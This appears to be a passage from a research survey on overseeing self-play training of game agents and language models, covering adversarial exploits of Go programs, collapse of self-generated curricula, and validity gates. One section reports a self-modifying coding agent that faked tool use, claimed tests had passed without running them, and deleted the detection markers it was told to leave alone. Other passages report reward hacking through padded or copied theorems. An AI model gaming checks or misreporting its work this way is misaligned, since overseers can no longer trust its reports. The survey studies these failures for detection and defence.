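It is unclear why millions of self-play games failed to expose any of this. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn to judge groups of stones by a local rule that fails on large rings, but the vision transformer's defeat counts against that being the full explanation. Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely cause, since an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. If both copies misjudge large rings in the same way, neither is likely to aim for one. They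 haven't shown this directly, and the cause may still be a general weakness of deep learning.

### Newer evidence from 2025 and 2026

Not all recent human wins against Go programs exploit blind spots. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), he won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory, which is ordinary good play. The result suggests that KataGo's lead over the best humans is smaller than many had assumed, at least when the program has 20 seconds per move and the human has five hours.

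A month later Ke Jie, a former opponent of AlphaGo, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them a nine-stone handicap. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) describes the method as playing chaotic moves and making the program follow along. His remark fits the earlier results, but it isn't a test of any particular version.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) found a related weakness outside Go. Its adversary removes some of the learner's actions instead of playing against it. In a family of simplified poker games, removing actions chosen by the adversary did more damage than removing them at random: 2.2 times as much in a version with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. The weakness appeared with five learning algorithms in seven environments, and extended training didn't fix it. The games are small and the attack is unusual,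 but the results make it less likely that Go is a special case.

### What strength against oneself leaves open

Game theorists measure this kind of weakness as exploitability: how much the best possible opponent gains over the result of perfect play. In a game with equal chances for both sides, a learner π has exploitability

E(π) = (highest win rate of any opponent against π) − 50%.

Nobody can compute exploitability for Go, but every adversary gives a lower bound on it. For the 2022 version of KataGo, the bound was 47 points out of a possible 50 at 4,096 positions per move, and 22 points at ten million positions per move.

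A learner's record against copies of itself gives no upper bound on its exploitability. Any program scores 50% against an exact copy, whether its exploitability is zero or 50 points. Wins against its ancestors are also weak evidence, because the ancestors may share its blind spots. An overseer can therefore use self-play results to show that a learner has become stronger in some respects, but not to rule out a loss to a weak opponent.

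### The same stagnation in language models

A proposer and a solver can also settle into a narrow routine. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) followed R-Zero through five iterations, using the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3. R-Zero rewards its proposer for questions on which the solver's answers agree about half the time. These are average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

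| Model | Untrained | R-Zero, iteration 3 | R-Zero, iteration 5 | R-Diverse, iteration 3 | R-Diverse, iteration 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

The smaller R-Zero model lost almost everything it had gained. R-Zero penalises its proposer for writing similar questions, and by that measure the questions were becoming more varied. But the penalty only compares wording within the current batch, so a proposer can avoid it by reusing old questions or by changing the story around the same calculation. For example, a problem about chickens and rabbits can need the same pair of equations as one about cars and wheels. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare new questions with the most similar earlier ones, the share it judged to be repeats rose from 71% to 84%.

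The alternative, R-Diverse, has a model write a short computer program to solve each question, using neutral variable names. A second model converts the program into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar solution methods end up close together. The proposer loses reward if a question is too close to any single earlier question or to the earlier questions on average. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data.

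Removing the memory of earlier questions cut the 4B model's score from 52.6 to 49.6, and removing the skill-based comparison cut it to 50.5, so both parts seem to matter. But even with R-Diverse, GPT-4o judged 53% of the questions in the last iteration to be repeats. Comparing solution programs also works best in mathematics, where most questions have a clear solution procedure.

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, looked more closely at when the proposer stops developing. In their version of R-Zero, nearly all the damage happened between the first and second iterations. At 4B parameters, the average share of the solver's answers that agreed rose from 0.50 to 0.86, so most questions had become too easy. The number of distinct question types, estimated from the questions' meanings, also stopped changing early.

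Two other measures stayed flat throughout, so they gave no warning. One was Self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the questions share. The other was a novelty rate, the share of questions that were far from every question in earlier iterations. The novelty rate also compared questions by meaning, so a measure that looks beyond wording can still miss the problem. By the last iteration, the 8B proposer wasn't doing well even by its own reward, since only 6.4% of its questions were of the intended difficulty.

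The proposed remedy is to block a new random 15% or 25% of the proposer's vocabulary in each batch, except the words and symbols it needs for formatting, so that it can't rely on a fixed template. For the 8B model, blocking 25% raised the solver's final average on six mathematics benchmarks from 39.4 to 43.8, compared with 38.9 for the untrained model. For the 4B model, blocking 15% raised the average from 38.3 to 39.3, but blocking 25% lowered it to 36.5.

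To check whether the questions themselves were better, Dineen and colleagues trained a fresh 4B model only on questions whose answers another model had confirmed. The model averaged 41.3 when trained on questions from vocabulary dropout and 38.2 when trained on ordinary ones. However, vocabulary dropout hurt performance when an 8B proposer wrote questions for a 4B solver, so it is not a safe default.

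The two papers report opposite results on which model size does worse. In Li and colleagues' runs, the 4B model fell back almost to its starting level, while the 8B model kept about 70% of its gain. In Dineen and colleagues' runs, the 4B model finished 8 points above its starting level and the 8B model only half a point. The two teams used different benchmarks and slightly different versions of R-Zero, so an overseer can't infer from model size alone how likely a run is to stagnate.

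### Attack a frozen copy first

The most informative test is to freeze the current learner and train a new exploiter against it, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. The AlphaStar league used exploiters during training, but here the overseer uses them only to measure the learner.

The exploiter's computation budget affects which weaknesses it finds. An exploiter limited to 1% of KataGo's training computation would have found the passing trick but probably not the ring attack. The overseer should report the exploiter's win rate together with how much computation it used and how much search the learner used, because a failure to find weaknesses means little without those figures.

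A single exploiter's failure is also weak evidence that an agent has no blind spots. In the nine rounds of attack and repair, three adversaries did badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat. The final adversary beat all of those versions even when they searched deeply, so Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck. It makes sense to run several exploiters from different starting points, including random ones. After a repair, the overseer should train a new exploiter, because the old one will almost always fail against the repaired version.

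An exploiter that beats the learner should next play some weaker opponents, because if it beats everybody it may just be a better player. If it loses to beginners, it has found a blind spot in the learner.

For a language model, the exploiter could be a new proposer that earns reward for tasks the frozen solver fails but a weaker model solves. The tasks would need answers that a program can check. The weaker model's success shows that the task is possible and not just very hard. If training an exploiter would take too much time or compute, one can search directly for situations in which the agent fails. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which collects a varied set of these situations and needs no training. It is faster, but it finds starting situations that cause trouble, not an opponent that can steer play towards them.

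### Compare independent runs

If the exploiters find nothing, the overseer should next match champions from separate runs against each other, as Miconi and Channon did with their virtual creatures. A champion that dominates its own run but loses badly to outsiders has probably overspecialised. The overseer should also compare how the champions behave.

*Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2014) describes the behaviour of simulated predator and prey robots by four measurements, including a robot's speed and its distance from the walls. In 23 of 30 ordinary runs, the predators converged on driving around at full speed until the prey came into view, then chasing it. Only one run explored two other approaches, including waiting by a wall for the prey to pass, although these worked about as well.

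Agreement between runs doesn't prove that they have found the best strategy, or the only good one, because it may come from a shared bias in the method. Different groups trained KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo separately, yet all three lost to the ring attack. Matches between them had not revealed this weakness, so comparing runs can't replace the exploiter.

### Measure skills, then disturb the run

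The overseer should then measure how much the tasks or strategies vary in the skills they require. This measurement must compare batches across the whole run, since a proposer can make each batch varied by recycling earlier ones. It should start right after the first iteration, because Dineen and colleagues found that most of the collapse had happened by the second. If the training reward already includes one measure of variety, the overseer needs a different one. People can also sort a small random sample of tasks by solution method, which is slow but hard for a proposer to game.

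A run that has produced few skills is narrow but not necessarily stuck. To test whether it is stuck, the overseer can copy the run, disturb the copy for a while, then remove the disturbance and watch what happens. In a game, the disturbance might be starting matches from positions that self-play rarely reaches, or replacing part of the population with outsiders. For a language model, it might be mixing in outside tasks or blocking part of the proposer's vocabulary. An undisturbed copy should run alongside for comparison.

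If the disturbed copy does better on the outside tests, the original run was stuck, and the same disturbance would probably help it. If the copy returns to its old behaviour and scores, the training rules lead back to that state, and the overseer will have to change the reward or the choice of opponents. A good state can also be stable. Two perfect players of rock–paper–scissors, if disturbed, would return to playing each move a third of the time. The overseer therefore needs the outside tests to tell whether the state is mediocre.

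### Does rewarding novelty help?

Novelty search is the most direct remedy for a lack of variety. It scores an individual by how differently it behaves from others, whether or not it wins. If b(x) is the list of measurements that describes x's behaviour, its novelty is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours, n₁ to n_k, among current and past individuals:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × Σ distance(b(x), b(nᵢ)).

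Gomes and colleagues compared several ways of using this score, running each 30 times. Their combined method selects by novelty but gives individuals with below-median fitness a score of zero. The best scores in the table come from a tournament against top opponents from all the methods, and the last column shows how evenly the predators covered the range of successful behaviours.

| Selection | Best predator | Best prey | Coverage of good predator behaviours |
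|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Novelty for both sides | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Novelty for predators only | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Novelty for prey only | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Novelty and fitness combined | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Rewarding novelty produced more varied predators but did not clearly improve the best ones, and selecting for fitness alone produced the best prey. Rewarding only novelty in both predators and prey worked worst, because the search spent too much effort on unusual robots that were bad at the task. The combined method kept most of the strength and found the widest range of good predators.

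These results are in slight tension with those from language models, where more varied questions produced better solvers. One possible reason is that R-Diverse and vocabulary dropout still reward or select questions for suitable difficulty, so, like the combined method, they add variety without replacing usefulness. The robots' task was also simple, and ordinary coevolution already found good predators, so there was less for variety to improve.

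Gomes and colleagues also cite an earlier attempt to reward individuals for producing a wide spread of scores among their opponents. It failed because those individuals usually posed little challenge. An overseer who adds a diversity reward should also set a minimum standard of difficulty or performance, then repeat the exploiter test, because a more varied population may still share an important weakness, as the many Go programs did.

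Training methods that keep a population of strategies, such as PSRO, might remove such weaknesses automatically. Both Go papers suggest trying these methods, but neither tried them, and they would require more computation than ordinary self-play. In the meantime, novelty search may be most useful for building the outside test set, which benefits from a wide range of competent opponents even if none is the strongest.

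## Checking that tasks and rewards stay valid

When a language model writes its own training tasks, its reward can rise even as the tasks become nonsensical or the answers used to mark them become wrong. This is the most serious failure for an overseer, because training then makes the model worse while its scores improve. A milder failure is also common, where the tasks are valid and the answers are marked correctly, but solving the tasks no longer helps the model with anything else.

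### The loop in Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a model to reason without any human-written problems. One model plays both proposer and solver. Each task consists of a short Python program, an input, and the output the program gives for that input. The solver sees two of these and has to supply the third. (When the missing part is the program, it sees several inputs and outputs and a short description.) A typical round has five steps:

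1. The proposer looks at some earlier tasks and writes a different program, with an input for it.
2. A computer runs the program. The data gate rejects the task if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses a banned software package, or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. If the task passes, the output becomes the correct answer, and the task joins a store of valid tasks.
4. The solver attempts the task, and the computer checks its answers.
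5. The system rewards both roles and updates the model they share.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If it succeeds on a share s of its attempts, the proposer earns 1 − s, or nothing if s is 0 or 1. The proposer therefore earns 0.75 for a task that the solver gets right a quarter of the time. Either role loses 1 point for a badly formatted response.

Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a function that returns its input unchanged. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the training tasks were about code. These gains show that a model can learn from invented tasks when a computer supplies the answers.

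The two-run check takes little compute but lets some bad tasks through. Suppose a program gives its usual output 95% of the time and a different one otherwise. Two runs agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90%, so the program will probably pass. Ten runs would still agree about 60% of the time. A program that returns today's date would pass any number of runs made in quick succession, but its stored answer would be wrong the next day. An overseer can catch some of these bad tasks by rerunning a sample of stored tasks days later and on a different machine.

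### How agreement replaces correctness

Some systems, such as R-Zero, reward the solver for agreeing with its own other answers rather than with answers supplied by a computer. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how such rewards interact with the data gate. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to predict the outputs of Python programs in a loop much like Absolute Zero's.

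Each role has one of two rewards, grounded or intrinsic. A solver with a grounded reward gets 1 if its answer matches the program's output and 0 if it doesn't. A solver with an intrinsic reward attempts each task 16 times, and the reward for each answer is the share of the 16 answers that agree with it. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate on eight fresh attempts. This reward is grounded if those attempts are marked against the program's real output, and intrinsic if they are marked against the output the proposer claimed.

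The intrinsic–grounded gap measures how far agreement has drifted from correctness. If a share p_a of the attempts give answer a, the average agreement reward is the sum of the squared shares, so

gap = Σ p_a² − p_correct.

Suppose the correct answer is 7. Nine of the 16 attempts give 0, four give 7, and the other three each give a different wrong answer.

| Answer | Attempts | Agreement reward | Difference from the group average |
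|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (wrong) | 9 | 0.56 | +0.17 |
| 7 (correct) | 4 | 0.25 | −0.14 |
| Others (wrong) | 1 each | 0.06 | −0.33 |

The solver therefore learns to answer 0 more often and 7 less often. The gap between reward and accuracy is 0.39 − 0.25 = 0.14. If training continues until all 16 attempts answer 0, the reward is 1, the accuracy is 0 and the gap is 1. All the attempts then score the same, so the reward can no longer teach the solver to change its answer.

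The same process helps when the majority is right, which is why these rewards often work at first. The gap can also be negative. If eight attempts are correct and the other eight each give a different wrong answer, the average reward is 0.28 and the gap is −0.22. A rising gap is therefore a better warning than any fixed value.

### Seven combinations of reward and gate

Pu and colleagues ran seven combinations on the Python task and repeated them on a tiny artificial language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number. With the gate on, the system admitted only tasks whose program ran and gave the same output twice; otherwise, it admitted anything it could parse. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 0.14 on the Python task and 0.53 on the artificial language.

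| Proposer reward | Solver reward | Gate | Python accuracy | Artificial-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

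On the Python task, all runs learned when the gate was on and collapsed when it was off. The solvers with intrinsic rewards fell into the agreement trap, and their gap reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps. Once the solver had settled on a wrong answer, bad tasks earned higher rewards than clean ones, because ambiguous tasks are the easiest to agree on. Low rewards therefore didn't limit the influence of bad tasks on training.

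The solvers with grounded rewards failed for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output could change between runs, for example because it depended on the order in which Python stored a set. Checking answers against the real output doesn't help much when that output keeps changing. Output can't vary this way in the artificial language, and there the grounded solvers stayed close to their starting accuracy even without the gate.

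The artificial-language test had only 150 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are much too large to be chance. The gains are less certain, since one ungated run's score of 0.58 is hard to distinguish from a gated run's 0.60.

Pu and colleagues also report a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". With the gate off and a solver rewarded for agreement, the Python run collapsed faster when the proposer's reward was grounded. They attribute this to the grounded proposer writing cleaner tasks, on which the solver reaches agreement more quickly. The evidence is thin, since it compares only how fast two runs reached the same outcome, and in the artificial language the run with the grounded proposer ended with the higher accuracy. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that making one role more truthful makes the whole loop safer.

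### What happens when the gate leaks

Real gates let some invalid tasks through, so Pu and colleagues also tested partial leaks. They used intrinsic rewards for both roles and admitted a fixed share of the tasks that failed the check, from 0% to 100%.

At a leak rate of 5%, the intrinsic–grounded gap in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the output-prediction test fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak rate, but it was 0.004 at 40%. An overseer who watched only this test would have seen almost nothing wrong at 20%, although the gap was already a clear warning at 5%.

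A broader test, which averaged output prediction with easier and less closely related tasks, was even slower to show the damage. At a leak rate of 40%, the run scored 0.329 on it, up from 0.313 at the start, while the run with a strict gate reached 0.619. The leak had wiped out nearly all of the gain, but the result would look normal if compared only with the starting score. The overseer should therefore report each kind of task separately, and compare each run with a healthy run as well as with its own starting point.

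The leak rate is not the share of bad tasks in the training pool. If a share f of the proposals fail the check and a share ε of those get through, the share of the pool that is invalid is

εf / (1 − f + εf).

If a filter accepts every valid task and 5% of invalid ones, about 5% of the accepted tasks will be invalid when half the proposals are invalid, and 31% when nine in ten are. A filter that was good enough early in a run can become inadequate as the proposer gets worse, even though the filter hasn't changed. The overseer should therefore measure the quality of the tasks in the pool.

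Leaks can also take a long time to do harm. In one run, Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then let in 5% of the failed tasks. The run did about as well as the strict one until step 400, but by step 450 its accuracy was 0.420, against 0.674 for the strict run. Yet a 5% leak from the start had hardly reduced accuracy. The two results suggest that the outcome of a small leak varies a lot between runs, so the 20% figure should not be read as a safe limit.

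Fixing the gate doesn't remove the bad tasks it has already admitted. In these experiments, the pool held up to 16,384 tasks and dropped the oldest first, so a bad task could keep returning for many steps. After finding a leak, the overseer should run the repaired gate over the whole pool and restore a copy of the model saved before the gap began to rise.

A strict gate can also stall learning. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, and the solver stopped improving once it had exhausted the stored ones. None of the runs with a leaky gate did better than the strict run. Pu and colleagues suggest bringing in tasks from outside rather than loosening the gate.

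### Collapse on valid tasks

Earlier results contradict Pu and colleagues' conclusion that a strict gate is enough to keep self-play stable whatever the reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on problems written by people, so a gate would have had nothing to reject. The model answered each problem 32 times, and an answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer.

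On a set of 17,398 competition-style problems, the model at first improved about as fast as one trained with the correct answers. After 400 to 600 steps, its accuracy on held-out tests peaked and then collapsed, just as the reward it gave itself jumped. It had learned to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question, which maximized the reward because the reward only measured agreement among its answers.

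*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained with majority voting that correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same with a problem about a spinning wheel. All its other attempts also ended in 0, so each one matched the majority and earned the full reward. The model could still do the calculations, but training had taught it to ignore the results.

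*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that this is a general problem with rewards based on a model's own confidence. These rewards strengthen whatever the model already prefers, which helps while its preferences are mostly right. Every such method tested eventually collapsed, even with careful tuning.

The gated runs in *Survive or Collapse* may have avoided collapse because they were short (at most 700 steps) or because the proposer kept writing problems close to the solver's level. Shafayat and colleagues found that easier problems delay collapse. It is safer for an overseer to assume that removing the gate can ruin a run under any reward, and that even with the gate, self-agreement may not stay safe indefinitely.

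### Valid problems that stop helping

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied a loop in which wrong answers are hardly a concern, because the solver writes proofs in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks every step. The goal was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems, ranging from school to undergraduate level.

For each theorem the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer writes a related but easier one, and the solver attempts each one eight times. The proposer gets no reward if the solver never proves the new theorem, or if the new theorem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. Otherwise, its reward is 1 minus the solve rate.

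With this reward alone, the proposer gradually shifted to theorems whose conclusions were long chains of "or" clauses. The share of such conclusions rose from under 10% to well over 80%, and the average conclusion became nearly ten times as long as in the original theorems. "A or B or C" is true if any one of them is, so a proposer can add clauses without making the theorem false. The solver has to find the one clause it can prove, which makes the problem harder without making it more instructive.

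Bailey and colleagues' method, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role called the Guide, a frozen copy of the starting model that grades each new theorem. It gives 0 to 5 for relevance to the unsolved theorem, 0 to 4 for the complexity of the conclusion, and 1 if there are unnecessary assumptions. The score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

with a minimum of 0. Any theorem with a complexity of 3 or 4 also gets 0. A theorem with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no unnecessary assumptions scores 6. If the proposer adds several unrelated "or" clauses to it, the complexity rises to at least 3 and the score drops to 0. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by the reward for difficulty.

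With the Guide, the new theorems stayed about as short and simple as the original ones. Bailey and colleagues fitted a saturating growth curve to each run to estimate the share of theorems the solver would eventually prove. The estimate was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a small difference given the uncertainty of about 1.1 points in each. Better evidence for the Guide is that the run with it was ahead throughout training, even though the run without it produced far more theorems that the solver could learn to prove.

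Three other comparisons help to explain what went wrong:

- **Frozen proposer:** When the proposer never learned, it couldn't drift, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem it wrote. The run did better than training on the original theorems alone, but worse than either run with a learning proposer.
- **No target theorem:** When the proposer no longer saw an unsolved theorem and had no Guide, it wrote plenty of difficult problems. They were no help at all with the original theorems.
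- **A different training rule for the solver:** Under a popular rule called CISPO, the solver's entropy collapsed, meaning that it gave nearly the same response every time. The proposer then earned almost no reward, and the invented theorems brought no benefit.

The last result shows that a fault in one role can show up in the other. A proposer that stops learning, for example, may be reacting to a solver whose outputs have lost their variety. The overseer should log the solver's entropy alongside the proposer's reward to see which changed first.

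The Guide may also miss new kinds of fault, a weakness that the results can't show. Bailey and colleagues wrote its grading rules after a long trial run in which they read the generated theorems, noted their faults and adjusted the instructions, so it is good at catching the faults they had already seen. *CompassPlay* (2026) shows how easily a new fault can appear. It uses the same 3,323 theorems, but its proposer starts from a theorem that the solver has already proved. The proposer gets a higher reward if training on the new theorem would change the solver in much the same way as training on the old one. The easiest way to do that is to copy the old theorem. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies, many of them with only the names changed. Reducing the reward for theorems that shared many words and symbols with the original suppressed the copying.

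All of those copies were valid theorems. Lean would also accept a proof of any conclusion from contradictory assumptions, such as x > 3 and x < 2. A checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but people still need to read a sample of the theorems.

### Measuring whether tasks can teach anything

A more general measure comes from Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. They ask how much reusable structure a particular model can learn from a set of tasks. To estimate it, they train the model on the set and add up, over every token (a word or piece of a word), how much better it predicts that token after training than when it first met it:

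learnable information ≈ Σ (first prediction error − final prediction error).

Suppose the error is measured in bits per token. The error on trivial tasks might stay at 0.2, because the model has nothing to learn. The error on random strings might stay at 8, because there is no pattern to find. On tasks with a pattern the model can learn, the error might fall from 3 to 1, an improvement of 2 bits per token. To avoid counting memorisation as learning, Liu and colleagues also check the model's predictions on tasks it hasn't trained on.

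Liu and colleagues applied this measure to a self-play run modelled on Absolute Zero. The learnable information in the tasks rose and fell from round to round instead of growing, while the solver got worse and the proposer's tasks became repetitive. They recommend improving the proposer and the checker along with the solver, giving the model more capacity as training goes on, and having it look for outside information. Their experiments support the diagnosis but don't test a system with all of these remedies. They also warn that the measure is new, and that tasks can contain plenty of learnable structure that is useless for the job at hand. An overseer can take a low value as a sign that a batch is probably worthless, but a high value doesn't show that the batch is good.

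### When the learner can edit the evidence

The checks so far assume that the learner can't interfere with them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when it can. The paper describes a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own program while the language model inside it stays fixed. Over 80 rounds, the agent's success rate on a benchmark of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%.

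Zhang and colleagues noticed that the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes faked tool use. In one log it reported that all six software tests had passed, although it hadn't run any. They had the system try to reduce this behaviour. To detect it, the agent's program added special markers to the record of every real tool call. If the markers appeared in text written by the model, the model was imitating a tool call instead of making one.

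One version of the agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by actually reducing the problem. Another got a perfect score after only two rounds of changes by removing the markers the detector looked for, although it had been instructed not to change them. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agent, which reduced this kind of cheating but didn't prevent it. The cheating was more frequent when they left the code visible.

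Anyone who kept the highest-scoring agent would have picked the one that cheated. The code change revealed the cheating, and the system records every such change. A better defence is to collect the evidence where the agent can't edit it. For example, the isolated environment in which the agent runs could keep its own list of tool calls, which the overseer could compare with the agent's log. A data gate's code, settings and list of rejected tasks should also be out of the learner's reach.

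### Is the cause in the data or the reward?

The two main papers give different explanations for why self-play fails. Pu and colleagues blame the data and say that researchers pay too much attention to rewards. Bailey and colleagues blame the proposer's reward and change it. Pu and colleagues describe the two remedies as complementary, because a gate controls which tasks enter training and the Guide affects which tasks the proposer learns to write.

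The results are easier to reconcile than the explanations. Bailey and colleagues' loop already had what the gate provides, since Lean never accepts a false proof and the solver trained only on theorems it had proved. Their run without the Guide didn't collapse and still did better than training without invented theorems, though not as well as it could have. False or ambiguous answers can destroy abilities the model already has, whereas pointless but valid tasks mainly waste computing time. The timing also fits, since Pu and colleagues' ungated runs failed within a few hundred steps, while the "or" clauses became a serious problem only after about four million attempted proofs.

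The two papers do disagree about what to fix first. Pu and colleagues have the better case, because no reward they tried could rescue a run with ambiguous answers. But their broader claim that what enters training matters more than how it is scored goes too far, since Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed because of its reward even though its data was good.

An overseer can find out which fault a run has by freezing it and testing a sample of the admitted tasks:

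1. Rerun the tasks, or have somebody solve them independently. If the stored answers don't hold up, the gate is at fault.
2. If the answers are right, compare the solver's reward with its accuracy on the same tasks. If the reward is much higher, the reward is at fault.
3. If both are sound, train a fresh copy of the starting model on the tasks and test it on outside problems. If it doesn't improve, the tasks are valid but useless, and the proposer's reward needs to change.

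### When no program can check the answers

Many important tasks, such as giving advice or judging an argument, have no automatic checker like Python or Lean. The overseer then depends on the human-checked questions in the outside reference set, but there needn't be many of them. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, setting aside 1% of the problems was enough to find a good point to stop training, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test they used. That 1% was about 174 problems, which gives a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, small enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but not a slow decline.

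They also found two ways to make self-agreement more stable. One is to have a fixed early copy of the model vote on the answers, so that the solver can't change the answers by changing its own behaviour. This worked about as well as the moving vote and didn't collapse, but the fixed copy's mistakes stay in the training data permanently. The other is to train only on the third of the problems where the model's answers agree most at the start, which can be done without knowing the correct answers. Training then kept improving the model over three passes through the data. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes newer safeguards of this kind, including one that activates when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. It concludes that these safeguards reduce the problem, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

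Another option is to use an imperfect checker. Bailey and colleagues suggest having the proposer write tests for its coding problems, or using a second model to mark mathematics written in ordinary language. They note that people learn from problems they set themselves even though they cannot check their answers perfectly. Pu and colleagues cite work in which a checker that was wrong up to 15% of the time did little harm, but that work used a fixed set of tasks. In self-play, the proposer can learn to write exactly the tasks the checker gets wrong, so an error rate measured before training may not hold during it. Tests written by the proposer are especially risky, because a proposer that gets a problem wrong can make the same mistake in its tests.

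The overseer should therefore have people check a random sample of admitted tasks at regular intervals. If 5% of the tasks are invalid, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If 1% are invalid, the same chance requires a sample of 299. Checking some of the tasks on which the solver gives the same answer every time would also help, since that answer could be wrong. The random sample also gives an estimate of the intrinsic–grounded gap, even if nobody can calculate the gap for the whole pool.

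The overseer can detect some collapses without knowing the correct answers. In both examples of collapse under majority voting, the model gave the same final answer to unrelated questions. The overseer can therefore count how often the most common final answer appears across a varied batch and compare that with the count at the start of training. This check won't catch a model that is wrong in a different way on each question. If people can't check even a small sample of answers, the overseer should keep self-agreement training short and use it only to make a model more consistent at tasks it can already do.

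## Measuring open-endedness

A training run can stop producing anything new even when its tasks are valid, its answers are correct and its sides are evenly matched. Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated worlds to study evolution, have tried since the early 1990s to measure whether a system is still producing novelty. This is difficult because noise, random drift and the return of old ideas can all look like innovation.

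### Simulated worlds that level off

The ecologist Thomas Ray built one of the first such worlds, Tierra, around 1990. In Tierra, small programs copy themselves in the memory of a simulated computer. Copying errors produce mutants, and the system deletes programs when the memory fills up. Ray started with a single program of 80 instructions. Its descendants included parasites of only 45 instructions, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. Hosts that resisted the parasites evolved next, followed by programs that exploited the parasites. Ray hadn't designed any of these, but after this early burst of novelty, new programs were mostly variations on earlier ones.

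Avida, which dates from a few years later, gives programs extra running time for performing logical operations on numbers. In an experiment published in 2003, 23 of 50 populations evolved the hardest of nine rewarded operations, building on simpler ones they had evolved earlier. Once a population can perform every rewarded operation, no new operation is left to reward.

Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025) write in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* that complexity stops growing in most artificial evolutionary systems. Counting new genotypes would not reveal this plateau, because many mutations create a genotype that has never existed before, whether or not it does anything new.

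### Counting what lasts

*Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life* (Bedau and Packard, 1992) introduced a way to look for useful novelties by their persistence. The most widely used version comes from *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998). Researchers first choose which components to track, such as genotypes or families of species. Each component has a counter that increases by one for every time step in which the component exists. The diversity, D, is the number of components that exist at a given time, and the mean activity is the sum of their counters divided by D.

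A useless genotype can also last a long time by luck, so Bedau and colleagues run a "neutral shadow" beside the real system. The shadow has the same mutation rate, and whenever an individual reproduces or dies in the real run, a randomly chosen individual does the same in the shadow. Genotypes in the shadow last only by chance, so its activity is the baseline to subtract from the real system's activity.

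In this toy example, both runs have four individuals and start with two copies of genotype A and two of B. The number after each letter is that genotype's counter.

| Step | Real run | Diversity | Mean activity | Shadow | Shadow's mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, B1 | 2 | 1.00 | A1, B1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | A2, B2, C1 | 3 | 1.67 | A2, B2, G1 | 1.67 |
| 3 | A3, C2, D1 | 3 | 2.00 | B3, G2, H1 | 2.00 |
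| 4 | A4, C3, E1 | 3 | 2.67 | G3, H2, I1 | 2.00 |
| 5 | C4, E2, F1 | 3 | 2.33 | G4, H3, I2, J1 | 2.50 |
| 6 | C5, E3 | 2 | 4.00 | H4, I3, J2 | 3.00 |

By step 6, C has survived for five steps and the real run is ahead of the shadow. But the shadow was ahead at step 5, so this run is much too short to show whether C is useful.

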